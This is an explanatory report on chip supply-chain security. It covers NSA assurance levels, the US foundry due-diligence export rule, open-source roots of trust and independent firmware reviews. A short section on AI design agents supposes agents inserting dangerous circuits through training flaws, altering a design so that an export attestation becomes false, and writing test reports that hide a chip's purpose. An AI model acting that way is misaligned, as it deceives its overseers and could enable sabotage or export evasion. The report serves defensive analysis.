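NSA rates an attack by the access, technology and investment it requires and by how useful it would be to the attacker. Usefulness depends on the value of the effect and on "targetability", meaning how well the attacker can control where and when the effect happens. Each level includes the attacks of the levels below it.

| Factor | LoA1 | Added at LoA2 | Added at LoA3 |
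| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | One available point, such as an internet-connected network, one American without a security clearance, or a foreign-owned supplier | One difficult point, such as an air-gapped (disconnected) network or one cleared American; or several available points | Several difficult points, such as people in different parts of the design team |
| Technology | Public tools and research | Methods that research has shown to work but nobody sells | Methods that a known adversary could feasibly develop |
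| Investment | About six person-years or less | At most 50 work-years | A national programme |
| Value of effect | Disables a system or takes it over | Creates a weakness for later use | Degrades performance |
| Targetability | The attacker controls when and where it strikes | It affects only some systems, and the attacker cannot choose which | The attacker has little control over the result |

An attack that exceeds any LoA1 limit is classed at a higher level. For example, an engineer without a clearance might add a circuit that shuts a chip down when it receives a particular message. She needs only her own access, ordinary EDA software and a few months, so this is an LoA1 attack. The same sabotage by an engineer with a clearance would be an LoA2 attack, because NSA treats cleared people as harder to recruit.

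A factory worker could alter the manufacturing process so that the chips wear out early, at a time nobody can predict. This attack may be cheap, but it is of little use to an attacker who cannot time it, so only LoA3 systems have to consider it. That ranking makes sense for a weapon that has to work on a particular day, but less so for a large data centre, where thousands of identical accelerators could fail within a few months of one another and harm the owner even if the attacker had no control over the date.

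Even the lowest level assumes a serious opponent, since six person-years could mean six specialists working for a year to sabotage one chip. Because TSMC is foreign-owned, NSA would count it as an available point of access for every chip it manufactures, and an LoA1 chip would need protection against cheap, controllable attacks by its own foundry.

At LoA3, NSA expects a separate analysis for each system, because guarding against every expensive and barely useful attack would be impractical. At LoA1 and LoA2, programmes can choose from lists of protections that JFAC has already evaluated. NSA says a chip "can be considered to have achieved" its level while those protections are in place. The level therefore describes the precautions taken, and an LoA1 chip could still contain a trojan that they missed.

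### One safeguard at three levels

NSA wrote its first detailed guides for field programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose function the owner sets after manufacture by loading a configuration file. An engineer writes RTL for an FPGA much as for any other chip, but there is no tape-out, because the FPGA maker has already built the silicon. The configuration file takes the place of the layout file, and someone who can replace it can change the chip's function years after delivery.

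NSA published its LoA2 guide, *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), in February 2023 and its LoA3 guide that June. The current version of its LoA1 guide, *DoD Microelectronics FPGA LOA1 Best Practices*, is from May 2024. Each of the three levels has a separate review process for bought-in circuit blocks.

NSA's definitions of access explain why the same safeguard has to become stricter from one level to the next. They do not include a two-person rule, but a company that already has one can use them to work out which attackers the rule would stop. It can do the same for a repeated build, in which a second computer runs the design software again and engineers compare the two results. The last two columns below are inferences from the definitions, not requirements.

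| Level | Attackers to expect | When a second reviewer would help | When a repeated build would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoA1 | One uncleared person, or one internet-connected network | The reviewer is outside any group that NSA counts as one point of access | The second computer is on a separate network |
| LoA2 | One cleared person, several uncleared people, or one air-gapped network | At least one of the two people has a clearance | At least one of the two networks is air-gapped |
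| LoA3 | Several people, cleared or not, or several well-protected networks | Two people may not be enough | Two builds may not be enough |

At LoA1, NSA treats foreign nationals in the same overseas office of a US company as a single point of access, so two of them approving each other's changes would count as one person. At LoA2, two uncleared engineers in different cities can both be working for the attacker. At LoA3, two cleared engineers can both be working for the attacker, so the programme needs evidence that does not depend on the honesty of any pair of people, such as tests by an outside laboratory.

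NSA also doubts how much a clearance proves. In a footnote to its definitions, it says that the government has no specific way to assess whether a person is likely to take part in sabotage, and that redundancy is an equally valid way to meet the requirement. Redundancy presumably means that no single person's work goes unchecked. This is the closest the definitions come to requiring two people, but the programme can choose the method.

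### The chip reports of August 2026

NSA released guidance for custom chips on 25 August 2026, four years after the definitions. It published a threat catalogue for ASICs and a report on best practices at LoA1. The catalogue sorts attacks into 18 categories, and the LoA1 report is the first of three, according to *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, IC News' summary of the agency's announcement. When NSA added these two documents to its public list, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, the LoA2 and LoA3 reports had not yet appeared there. The new reports rate attacks by the same five factors as before, according to *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026).

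Rambus lists threats at nearly every stage from specification to finished chip. Before hand-over, they affect design requirements, office computer systems, EDA software, bought-in blocks, RTL, design scripts, netlists, the foundry's process information, physical design and tape-out. After hand-over, they affect wafer manufacture, testing, the writing of individual settings into each chip, cutting, packaging and delivery. The list also includes user documentation, since false instructions could lead a customer to configure a sound chip unsafely.

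Published accounts of the LoA1 report describe these protections:

| Subject | What the accounts describe |
| --- | --- |
| Access to the design | Access according to each person's role, and protected computers for design work (Rambus) |
| Control of changes | Guidance on design repositories, and criteria that design files must meet before acceptance (Rambus) |
| Separate reviewers | No rule that a second person must approve a change or a tape-out |
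| Integrity of tools | Guidance on EDA software, which is also a category in the threat catalogue (Rambus, IC News) |
| Bought-in blocks | Guidance on blocks from outside suppliers (Rambus) |
| The layout file | Physical design and tape-out are among the stages where an attack could occur (Rambus) |
| After manufacture | Planning of verification and tests; packaging and delivery are also among the stages at risk (Rambus) |

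PQShield, which sells encryption designs for chips, goes further on two of these subjects in *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development*. It says the catalogue requires chip makers to treat bought-in encryption blocks as untrusted and have them independently verified. It also says LoA1 "mandates reconciliation checks on post-tapeout layout" to make sure nobody has removed the features that prevent a chip from leaking secrets through its power use or timing. Such a check could also cover mask preparation, which a manifest signed before hand-over does not.

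PQShield's word "mandates" is probably too strong. According to IC News's summary of the announcement, the report offers "multiple mitigation options" that users can choose from, and Rambus also describes a choice of protections. PQShield and Rambus both sell products that stricter rules would make more attractive, but only PQShield presents the options as obligations. The layout check is more likely to be one of several accepted ways to deal with a threat than a requirement for every programme.

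One firm obligation comes from the older rules. According to Rambus, the LoA1 report requires programmes to use DMEA-accredited suppliers and processes unless they request a waiver. (This waiver exempts a programme from a purchasing rule and is unrelated to waived design errors.) If an unaccredited supplier carries out any step of development or manufacture, the programme should also do extra validation of that work. A programme that had a 2 nm chip made at a commercial foundry should therefore expect to do this validation.

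The report lets each programme's government office and contractors assess their own threats and choose their own protections. This is reasonable because chips differ, and a fixed list might force a small sensor chip through checks designed for a cipher chip. But the same people also have to deliver the chip on time, and they may choose the cheapest option listed. A programme could reduce this risk by having a JFAC laboratory review its choices, though NSA offers this review mainly for difficult cases and LoA3.

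### AI design tools

None of these accounts of the 2026 reports mentions AI design tools. NSA's 2022 definitions of access and effort are about people, companies and networks, so a programme that uses a design agent has to work out how they apply to the agent.

Some of the definitions are easy to apply to AI agents. If an agent sends RTL over the internet to a model in an AI company's data centre, the design is on an internet-connected network, which NSA counts as an available point of access "regardless of other security measures". A commercial agent would also count as public technology, since that class includes the tools EDA companies sell.

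AI design agents could move some attacks to a lower level by reducing the human labour needed. For example, if sabotaging a chip takes 30 person-years of specialist work, it is an LoA2 attack. If agents could do four-fifths of that work, the attacker would need only six person-years, which is within the LoA1 limit. More chips would then need protection against the attack. NSA could solve this by measuring effort in money or computing time as well as human labour.

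An AI agent that writes or reviews the design is harder to classify. It has no nationality and cannot hold a security clearance, and NSA uses both to judge how easily an attacker could recruit someone. A cautious programme could treat all agents built on the same model as one point of access, because anyone who tampered with the model could influence all of them. Two such agents would then not count as two reviewers, even if they used separate accounts.

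The definition of assurance leaves another gap. It covers harm from an adversary and from known vulnerabilities, but it might not cover a dangerous circuit that an agent added because of a flaw in its training, with no attacker involved. Many of the same protections would still help, since a careful reviewer looks for unexplained circuits whatever their origin. But a programme that chose its protections only to stop an enemy might not check for an agent's own mistakes.

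### Why a commercial accelerator falls outside

The guidance is for defence programmes and their contractors. A company that designs accelerators for data centres has no duty to follow it. The accreditation rule does not normally apply either, because a commercial accelerator is not custom-made for a military use. NSA's definitions also do not apply to government systems whose failure would have smaller consequences than LoA1 describes.

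The military can buy commercial accelerators and put them in important systems. NSA anticipated this in 2022, when it listed nine guides that were available or planned, one at each of three levels of assurance for FPGAs, custom chips and commercial off-the-shelf parts. By late August 2026, its public list contained all three FPGA guides and the first for custom chips, but none for off-the-shelf parts. A programme that builds a commercial accelerator into an LoA2 system therefore has no published guide for that kind of chip.

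An accelerator could come under the rules if the department ordered its own design or had a company tailor a commercial one for a weapon. Even then, the 2026 report might not fit, because according to Rambus it mainly covers packages with a single die (one piece of silicon), although parts of it may apply to others. Leading accelerators usually combine several dies. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large processor dies and surrounds them with stacks of memory. A programme using such a chip would have to consider how each die could be used to attack the others. The report also excludes firmware, so the programme would need separate protection for the code that starts the chip and controls access to it.

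## The US rule on whose chips a foundry may make

Export law covers the commercial accelerators that the defence guidance leaves out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, issued what lawyers call the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Unlike defence accreditation, which vets a chip's suppliers, the rule makes foundries vet their customers. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that an advanced logic chip they make for a customer is a restricted data-centre chip, unless someone the US government trusts can vouch that it isn't.

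### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found that TSMC had manufactured a key computing die inside two Huawei AI processors, the Ascend 910B and 910C. The US had barred Huawei from receiving such chips since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered the dies in 2023 and 2024 as if they were its own products, then diverted them to Huawei, according to a letter to BIS from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026).

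The letter's estimates of roughly $500 million worth of wafers and "millions" of dies both come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, writes more cautiously of "potentially millions" in a letter published by the committee (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). No US agency seems to have released a count.

According to the Dutch technology site Tweakers, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo when the case came to light, and the US put Sophgo on a trade blacklist. Reuters reported in April 2025, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. Moolenaar still called that penalty "potential" in his letter of August 2026, and no settlement appears to be public. The Commerce Department, Huawei, Sophgo and TSMC did not respond when Reuters asked them to comment on the letter.

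As far as anyone has reported, TSMC built exactly the layout it received. The customer lied about who the chip was for and how powerful the finished product would be, so a release manifest with three valid signatures would not have exposed the deception.

### Why the customer's word was not enough

The US restricts AI chips by performance. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800. Under the thresholds that BIS set in October 2023, that is enough to put a data-centre chip in the restricted category, 3A090.a. A TPP of 1,600 is enough if the chip's performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92.

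BIS (2025) gives two reasons why a foundry often can't work out these numbers itself from the layout file it has. Contracts may forbid it from analysing a customer's confidential file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway.

BIS had previously told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM, which is memory stacked in layers and placed beside the processor) as a warning sign they had to investigate. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance threshold. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful.

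The 2025 rule therefore starts from facts that manufacturers can check. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can verify the transistor count with the company that packages the chip.

### The presumption and how to overcome it

The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It covers logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, and newer nodes have smaller numbers. In a non-planar transistor, the channel that carries the current stands up from the silicon instead of lying flat. Every leading accelerator meets this description, but so do many phone processors.

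When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, it must presume that the chip belongs in category 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The 2025 rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption. The first two appear in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), and BIS describes the third:

1. The designer has "approved" or "authorised" status and attests that the chip is below the performance threshold.
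2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and verifies the transistor count of the finished chip.
3. A packaging company on a BIS list does the packaging and attests to the transistor count.

The dividing lines are 30 billion transistors and the presence of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. The count covers the whole package, so a designer can't get under the transistor limit by splitting a large chip into smaller dies. Two 20-billion-transistor dies in one package count as 40 billion.

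Transistor count is only a rough guide to performance. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors, a die area of 814 square millimetres and a TPP of roughly 15,800. A chip a quarter the size of an H100 would have 20 billion transistors, a TPP of about 3,950 and a performance density of about 19, so it would be restricted despite its low transistor count. Without HBM, though, it would be much less useful for training large models. A low enough count removes only the presumption that a chip is restricted, so a foundry that knows such a chip's performance probably still has to treat it as restricted.

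### Approved and authorised designers

BIS lists approved designers by name. Its first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Cerebras, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla. A separate list named 24 packaging companies, including TSMC and Samsung.

Other designers can apply to a committee of several US agencies for approval. The committee considers an applicant's export record, relationships with other companies, ability to prevent diversion, and home country's export controls. It may also want to visit the applicant. Approved companies must report important changes promptly, and BIS can revoke their status.

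Authorised status was meant to cover chip designers temporarily, until BIS could vet them. Whether a company qualifies depends on where it and its owners are based and whether it agrees to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

| | Approved designer | Authorised designer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How it gets the status | A US committee vets it and BIS adds it to the list | It meets published criteria; after a deadline, it must also have applied for approval |
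| Where it may be based | Anywhere except Macau and arms-embargoed countries, including China | Taiwan, or countries in groups A:1 and A:5, which are mostly US allies |
| Ultimate parent company | Not in Macau or an arms-embargoed country | Not in Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
| Quarterly reports by the foundry | No | Yes |
| How long the status lasts | Until BIS changes or revokes it | Until the deadline, or 180 days with an application |

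The foundry sends BIS a completed questionnaire for each authorised designer. It covers whether the company is legitimate, whether it or anyone else in the transaction is on a US screening list, and whether there are general warning signs, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a customer that seems to be paying too much. If the foundry cannot explain away a "yes", it must investigate further before going ahead.

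The quarterly reports give the designer's name, address and contact person, and list the restricted or presumed-restricted chips the foundry sold, with product names, model numbers if known, and quantities. The first report was due on 31 May 2025 and covered the three months to 30 April.

BIS collects all this from foundries because few of them can make such chips, while many companies design them. This is efficient, but it leaves a commercial supplier to investigate its own paying customers. Warren asked BIS in July 2026 for all the reports and questionnaires since May 2025. BIS does not seem to have published how many warning signs they contained.

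### Doubts about enforcement and the rule of November 2026

The foundry rule depended on the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued the same month and which required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Foundries still had to presume that a chip was restricted, but it was no longer clear that a restricted chip needed a licence for every destination.

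Warren argued in her letter that the announcement had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the licence requirement that made it effective. Moolenaar called the situation ambiguous. To his knowledge, foundries including TSMC had kept following the rule, but he feared that one might decide it no longer applied. He proposed that BIS issue guidance or write the licence requirement into a separate regulation.

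BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), effective on 7 April 2026, moved the deadline for chip designers to apply for approved status from 13 April to 31 December 2026. Applicants may count as authorised for 180 days after applying, so a company that applies on the last day would keep authorised status until 29 June 2027. Designers apply by requesting an advisory opinion, and BIS expected the extension to lead to 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

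The notice leaves it unclear whether companies founded after the deadline can become authorised. In it, BIS says that it must receive applications by 31 December, but it changed only the date in the regulation. BIS said in 2025 that a designer could become authorised after the original deadline by meeting the criteria and applying. A new company can probably still do so, though a careful foundry would ask BIS first.

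BIS settled the larger dispute with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Most of it concerns data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and creates a separate licence requirement for foundries, much as Moolenaar had suggested. A foundry or packaging company now needs a licence to export a 3A090.a chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

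The November rule also stops many designers from relying on a transistor count. A designer can no longer use either packaging route if it is located in, or its ultimate parent is based in, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or any country in US country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 (D:5 includes China). Such a designer generally needs approved or authorised status instead, and Chinese companies cannot get either one.

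Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israel-based designers of advanced chips cannot become authorised either, because Israel is not in the eligible country groups, and that they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The rule could still change. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

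### Two orders in December 2026

Suppose Alphabet, Google's parent company, orders a new accelerator from TSMC on a 3 nm process. The chip is meant for data centres and far exceeds the performance threshold, so Alphabet has no reason to contest the presumption. TSMC checks that Alphabet is an approved designer, so the new worldwide licence requirement does not apply and TSMC does not have to send BIS a quarterly report on the order.

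Other controls still depend on where the chips go. Shipping them to China requires a licence. So does shipping them to Malaysia, unless the recipient is a US-based company or has a US parent, in which case the exporter has to file monthly reports instead. But the export rule never requires anyone to ask whether the layout is the version Alphabet's engineers approved.

In the second case, a new German start-up that is not on any BIS list orders a 5 nm chip with 20 billion transistors, no HBM and a TPP of 1,500. Its easiest route is to have TSMC package the chip in Taiwan and verify the transistor count, which is well below 30 billion. A listed packaging company such as ASE or Amkor could do the same.

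If the start-up wants bare dies, perhaps because it has found a cheaper packaging company that BIS does not list, it must qualify as an authorised designer. It gives TSMC the required information and attests that the chip is below the performance threshold. TSMC then completes the questionnaire. If TSMC reports the chips as presumed restricted, it includes them in its report for the quarter ending on 31 January 2027, due by 28 February. From 1 January the start-up would also need an application for approved status.

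If the start-up is based in Singapore and orders the same chip, neither packaging route is available, and it can't become authorised because Singapore is not in the eligible groups. Either the start-up has to obtain approved status or TSMC has to obtain a licence. If the start-up is instead in Germany but its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, it cannot apply for approved status, so TSMC has to obtain a licence.

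### Is the rule too broad?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, sent BIS comments and questions about the foundry provisions in March 2025, on the last day of the comment period (SIA 2025). Since the November 2026 changes, the industry has mainly complained that the rule is too broad. The 16 nm and 14 nm processes it covers are about ten years old, and televisions, phones and cars use chips made with them.

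Tom's Hardware, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC has held back several shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviews whether they comply. An unnamed source told Nikkei that the rule would delay many chip developers and hurt young companies in Asia. TSMC has not confirmed the pause, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). The presumption dates from January 2025, though Tom's Hardware presents it as new. The new rule lets fewer designers overcome the presumption by having someone count transistors.

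The rule also favours established companies. Most of the 33 designers on the first list are large, and a new competitor has to spend time on an application that Nvidia didn't need to make. BIS at first limited this problem by allowing any chip with a low enough transistor count, whoever designed it. The November rule removed that option for designers in the countries where BIS sees the greatest risk of diversion, so honest start-ups there have lost it because of what front companies did.

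The case for the rule rests on Sophgo's diversion of TSMC dies to Huawei. It is a strong case, because this is the one large diversion we know about and the rule would have blocked it. Moolenaar writes that before 2025, Chinese companies or their fronts "could simply lie" to a foundry about a chip's specifications and its final user. Under the 2025 rule, Sophgo could not have obtained approved or authorised status, so TSMC would have needed a licence to ship it bare dies. Without one, Sophgo would have had to let TSMC or a listed company package the dies, but Huawei needed them unpackaged for its own processors.

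A better disguised front company might still evade the rule. If Huawei had used a company in Taiwan with hidden Chinese ownership, that company could have claimed authorised status and attested to a false performance figure. The questionnaire might have exposed it, but only if TSMC had traced the ownership or noticed something odd about the order. The presumption seems justified for bare dies, because the foundry does not see the final product. The argument is weaker for a finished phone processor that a listed company has packaged and counted, wherever its designer is based.

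### What approval under the rule leaves out

A foundry that follows the rule learns some things about a chip with confidence and takes others on trust. Questions that matter for release approval do not come up at all:

| Question | Who answers it under the rule | How reliable the answer is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which process did the foundry use? | The foundry | Very, since it ran the process |
| How many transistors are in the package? | The foundry or a listed packaging company | Good enough for a limit of 30 billion, if the packager is honest |
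| Who owns the designer? | The designer and the foundry, and BIS for approved companies | Depends on how well they trace the owners |
| How fast is the chip? | The designer | Depends on the designer's honesty and competence |
| Is this the layout that the designer approved? | Nobody | No evidence |
| Does it contain a hidden circuit? | Nobody | No evidence |
| Who signed the release? | Nobody | No evidence |

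The last three omissions are reasonable for an export rule meant to keep powerful chips from certain buyers. But a place on the approved list, like defence accreditation, does not show that a particular layout is free of hidden circuits. The foundry also cannot see where a chip goes after the sale. Proposals such as the Chip Security Act would address this gap with location checks.

A January 2026 US rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China requires independent testing in the US to verify the chips' specifications (Federal Register, 2026). BIS could ask for similar tests when an authorised designer attests to a figure close to the threshold. These tests would expose a false performance claim, but not a trojan that stays inactive during the test.

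Attestations could also include a hash of the chip's layout file, which would let the foundry tell whether the designer had changed the file since making the attestation. The quarterly reports identify chips by product name, model number and quantity, but not by the version of the layout that the foundry manufactured. A company that already keeps a signed manifest could add the hash with almost no extra work.

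### What an attestation means when an agent designed the chip

BIS doesn't mention design agents (AI systems that write chip code or run design software over many steps) when it sets out who may vouch for a chip, and neither do the law firms' summaries of the November 2026 rule. BIS says that a company that has never designed chips and has no credible plans to do so cannot join the list of approved designers, because such companies "cannot attest to the performance specifications of ICs [integrated circuits] they have not designed".

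If a company uses an AI agent to design a chip, BIS would probably still treat the company as the designer, as it presumably does when EDA software turns the company's code into a layout. The company chose the specification, ordered the chip and can be held responsible for it. But BIS's reasoning depends on designers knowing their own chips, and an engineer who has read only an agent's summary may not know much more about the chip than an outsider.

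Performance is easier to check than most properties of a design. An engineer can estimate TPP from the number of arithmetic units, the operations each performs per clock cycle, the clock speed and the bit length of the numbers. But an agent could change one of these after the company has made its attestation.

This could happen with the German start-up's chip. Suppose its die measures 200 square millimetres and its TPP is 1,500, which is below both thresholds. An agent told to improve speed then finds a way to run the clock 10% faster, which raises the TPP to 1,650 and the performance density to 8.25. The chip now belongs in the restricted category and the attestation is false, although nobody lied. The transistor count may not have changed, so the packaging company would notice nothing.

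Agents also weaken the link between a design and a place. The rule depends on where the designer and its ultimate parent are based, but apparently not on who built the model that wrote the code. A German company that used a Chinese model for most of its design could still claim authorised status. That may suit the rule's purpose, since the chips would go to the German company, but the model's origin would matter more to someone worried about tampering.

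Agents could help front companies too. A firm with five employees that orders an advanced accelerator looks suspicious today, because such a design normally takes a large team. If agents make tiny design teams common, foundries will have less reason to question one. An agent could also write convincing specifications and test reports that hide a chip's real purpose. The foundry would then have to rely more on ownership records, payments and measurements of finished chips, which are harder to fake.

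A foundry could address this without waiting for BIS. Its contracts could require a named engineer to sign each attestation after calculating the TPP from the final design, and require the designer to measure the first samples before the foundry ships the rest. If the measured TPP is higher than the attested figure, the foundry could stop shipment while it still holds most of the chips.

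## Security blocks whose design and review are public

Companies that sell accelerators keep their RTL secret, so buyers can't see who reviewed it or what the tests covered. Two open-source projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, publish much of this information for one small part of a chip, the root of trust. This block holds secret keys and checks the firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls the chip) before the chip runs it. An attacker who controls the root of trust can usually get around the chip's other protections.

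### Where the two designs are used

OpenTitan develops individual hardware blocks and complete security chips made from them. Its silicon already ships in Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's operating system, according to OpenTitan's policy page *GenAI tools*.

Caliptra is a security block built into larger chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, and its code is public. CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts the project, lists data-centre processors, GPUs and solid-state drives as targets in its presentation *Caliptra* (2025). Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* explains that the block produces cryptographic proofs of the hardware protections in place. A cloud customer can use these proofs to check a remote machine before sending it confidential data. Microsoft says version 2.1 added key management for self-encrypting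 drives, as well as cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers.

It is unclear whether any AI accelerator on sale contains either design, so a buyer who wants to know has to ask the supplier. After talking to a few engineers, SemiAnalysis predicted in *Caliptra* that Microsoft and Google would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in all the computing, networking, memory and storage chips they buy for their data centres. That was an early forecast, and Nvidia's support for the project doesn't show that a particular Nvidia GPU includes the block.

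Anyone can contribute to Caliptra after signing a licence agreement. A committee of the four founding companies decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so if each company has one vote, three can overrule the fourth. The vote covers only the shared design, and each chip maker decides for itself when to tape out a chip that contains it.

### What an OpenTitan block must show at each stage

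OpenTitan gives every block separate grades for design (D) and verification (V), and publishes what engineers must finish to reach each one:

| Grade | Design | Verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D1, V1 | The RTL passes a basic test, and its registers are fully defined | The test environment works, and there is a written plan for tests and coverage |
| D2, V2 | Every feature in the specification is in the RTL | Every test in the plan exists |
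| D2S, V2S | Every planned defence against attack is in the RTL | Coverage meets its targets, and someone has checked the waivers |
| D3, V3 | Engineers have fixed all known bugs and cleared the warnings from automatic code checks | Engineers have closed the remaining coverage gaps and checked the waivers |

The detailed checklists are less strict than their labels suggest. In an early version of OpenTitan's *Signoff Checklist*, a specification that was about 90% complete satisfied the item named SPEC_COMPLETE, as long as it defined all the features.

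The engineers who maintain a block nominate it for the next grade. They change a text file in the repository and submit that change separately, with an explanation of how the block meets the criteria, so that others can object. OpenTitan's contribution rules allow only accounts on a published list to merge a change, and only after an explicit positive review. Two people have therefore normally seen each step, though the second may know the block much less well.

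OpenTitan's Technical Committee decides on final sign-off after a written proposal, and may first appoint people to examine the code. The review covers the specification, RTL, test plan, performance and software interface. It allows gaps in code coverage if someone has waived them, so a signed-off design may include lines that the tests didn't exercise. The project must also record the commit ID, a hash that identifies the exact version of the repository, so that outsiders can retrieve the RTL that the committee approved. No maker of a closed accelerator offers its customers this access.

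### Freezing the RTL and fixing late bugs

OpenTitan's *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions* sets ten milestones for a whole chip, M0 to M9. The RTL freeze comes at M4, when every block has reached D3 and at least V2, or V2S if it has security features. From then on, engineers may change the open RTL only to fix bugs.

At M5, every block must have reached D3 and V3. The committee signs off the blocks, and the project saves the RTL in a separate archive branch. Any later fix needs an engineering change order (ECO). Engineers must finish all approved ECOs before M6, and any further ECO after that delays tape-out. M7 is the release to the foundry.

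OpenTitan's process for changing a block after sign-off depends on the size of the change. If someone finds a bug, the block returns to development and goes through sign-off again, keeping its version number. Adding a few features creates version 1.1 with its grades reset, while the old version keeps its sign-off. A major redesign starts again from the specification as version 2.0.

Under the bug rule, two different designs can both be called version 1.0. If a chip maker says it used "OpenTitan UART 1.0" (a UART is a simple serial port), only the commit ID shows whether that was the design from before or after the fix.

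ECOs create a larger gap between the public record and the chip. If engineers find a fault in the block that stores keys a week after M5 and repair it directly in the netlist, the archive branch still contains the faulty RTL. Under OpenTitan's milestones, engineers contribute such fixes back to the open code "as necessary" by M9, which comes after they have tested the finished chips. Until then, the archive may describe a slightly different circuit from the one in the silicon.

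### A change to memory protection in the Earlgrey chip

Outsiders can follow much of the design and review of Earlgrey, a complete security chip from OpenTitan. The team taped out a first version for engineering samples and then revised it for production. In its April 2024 release notes, OpenTitan announced that the production design had reached M2, the milestone for a stable set of features. Every block had reached at least D2 and V1, as the project's general milestones require for M2. Blocks without major changes since the first tape-out were further along, at D2S or D3 and V2S.

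The notes list the major changes, including the removal of one layer of data scrambling in the chip's memories. Scrambling makes the contents harder to read for an attacker who gets direct access to the memory. Because this was a major change to circuits that had already been through a tape-out, the team committed in the notes to only D2 and V1 for the blocks involved, so their defences may still have needed work and new tests.

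Removing a layer of protection can be reasonable, for instance if it added too little security to justify keeping it, but a saboteur might also remove one. The release notes link to a public discussion of the change, so a suspicious buyer can read the reasons and ask a cryptographer to judge them. With a closed design, the buyer would probably never learn of the change.

### Independent reviews under S.A.F.E.

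Few chip makers will publish their RTL, but some will show it to a reviewer in confidence. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment, launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (S.A.F.E.) for this purpose in 2023. Only companies that OCP has approved may carry out the reviews. *About OCP S.A.F.E* lists two people from Google and one from Microsoft as contacts, and both companies buy large numbers of the devices under review.

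The programme mainly covers firmware. Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* cites concerns about the origin, quality and supply chain of the code that runs on processors, GPUs and other devices as the reason for the programme. According to NCC Group's *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, a guide by one of the reviewing companies, a review starts from a threat model, a written account of who might attack the device and how.

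Scope 3 is the first to cover hardware, and it tests resistance to physical attack. IOActive (2026), another reviewer, lists roots of trust, security processors and encryption circuits among the parts that may need it. Reviewers measure whether power use or timing leaks secrets and try to induce errors in the chip. An RTL review should "ideally" accompany these tests, so a Scope 3 report doesn't guarantee that anyone read the chip's design. The tests also concentrate on security circuits, but a trojan could be in the much larger part of an accelerator that does arithmetic.

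The reviewer writes a confidential full report for the device maker and a short one for publication. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* describes the short report as a signed, machine-readable file that names the maker and device, gives the hash of the firmware and scores each finding. A buyer could match it to a device like this:

1. The buyer downloads the short report and checks that the signature belongs to an approved reviewer.
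2. The buyer asks the device for the hash of the firmware it is running. A root of trust such as Caliptra can sign the answer.
3. If the two hashes match, the device is running the firmware that the reviewer examined. If the maker has since issued an update, they won't match, and the buyer needs a report on the new version.

The second step assumes that the root of trust is sound. A hidden circuit in it could return the approved hash while the chip ran something else, and the comparison would still succeed.

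Companies involved in S.A.F.E. disagree about how much a report proves. Microsoft says the reviewer's signed statement attests to the component's quality. NCC Group claims only that somebody performed a review in a common, standardised way. NCC Group's description is safer to rely on, since the scores come from one team working with limited time and whatever access the maker gave it.

The published reports are also a selected group. Only the device maker can submit a report to OCP, and it may wait until it has fixed the flaws or never publish. The short report gives results after repairs and retesting, so a clean report may follow a review that found serious problems. Nobody seems to have published a count of findings across the programme, so it is impossible to say how often reviews uncover a dangerous flaw.

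S.A.F.E. originally had no list of features that a secure device must have. OCP added one in January 2026 with a companion standard called S.O.L.I.D., according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. Buyers can now ask whether a device meets specific requirements as well as whether someone reviewed it.

### How smart-card makers protect designs and masks

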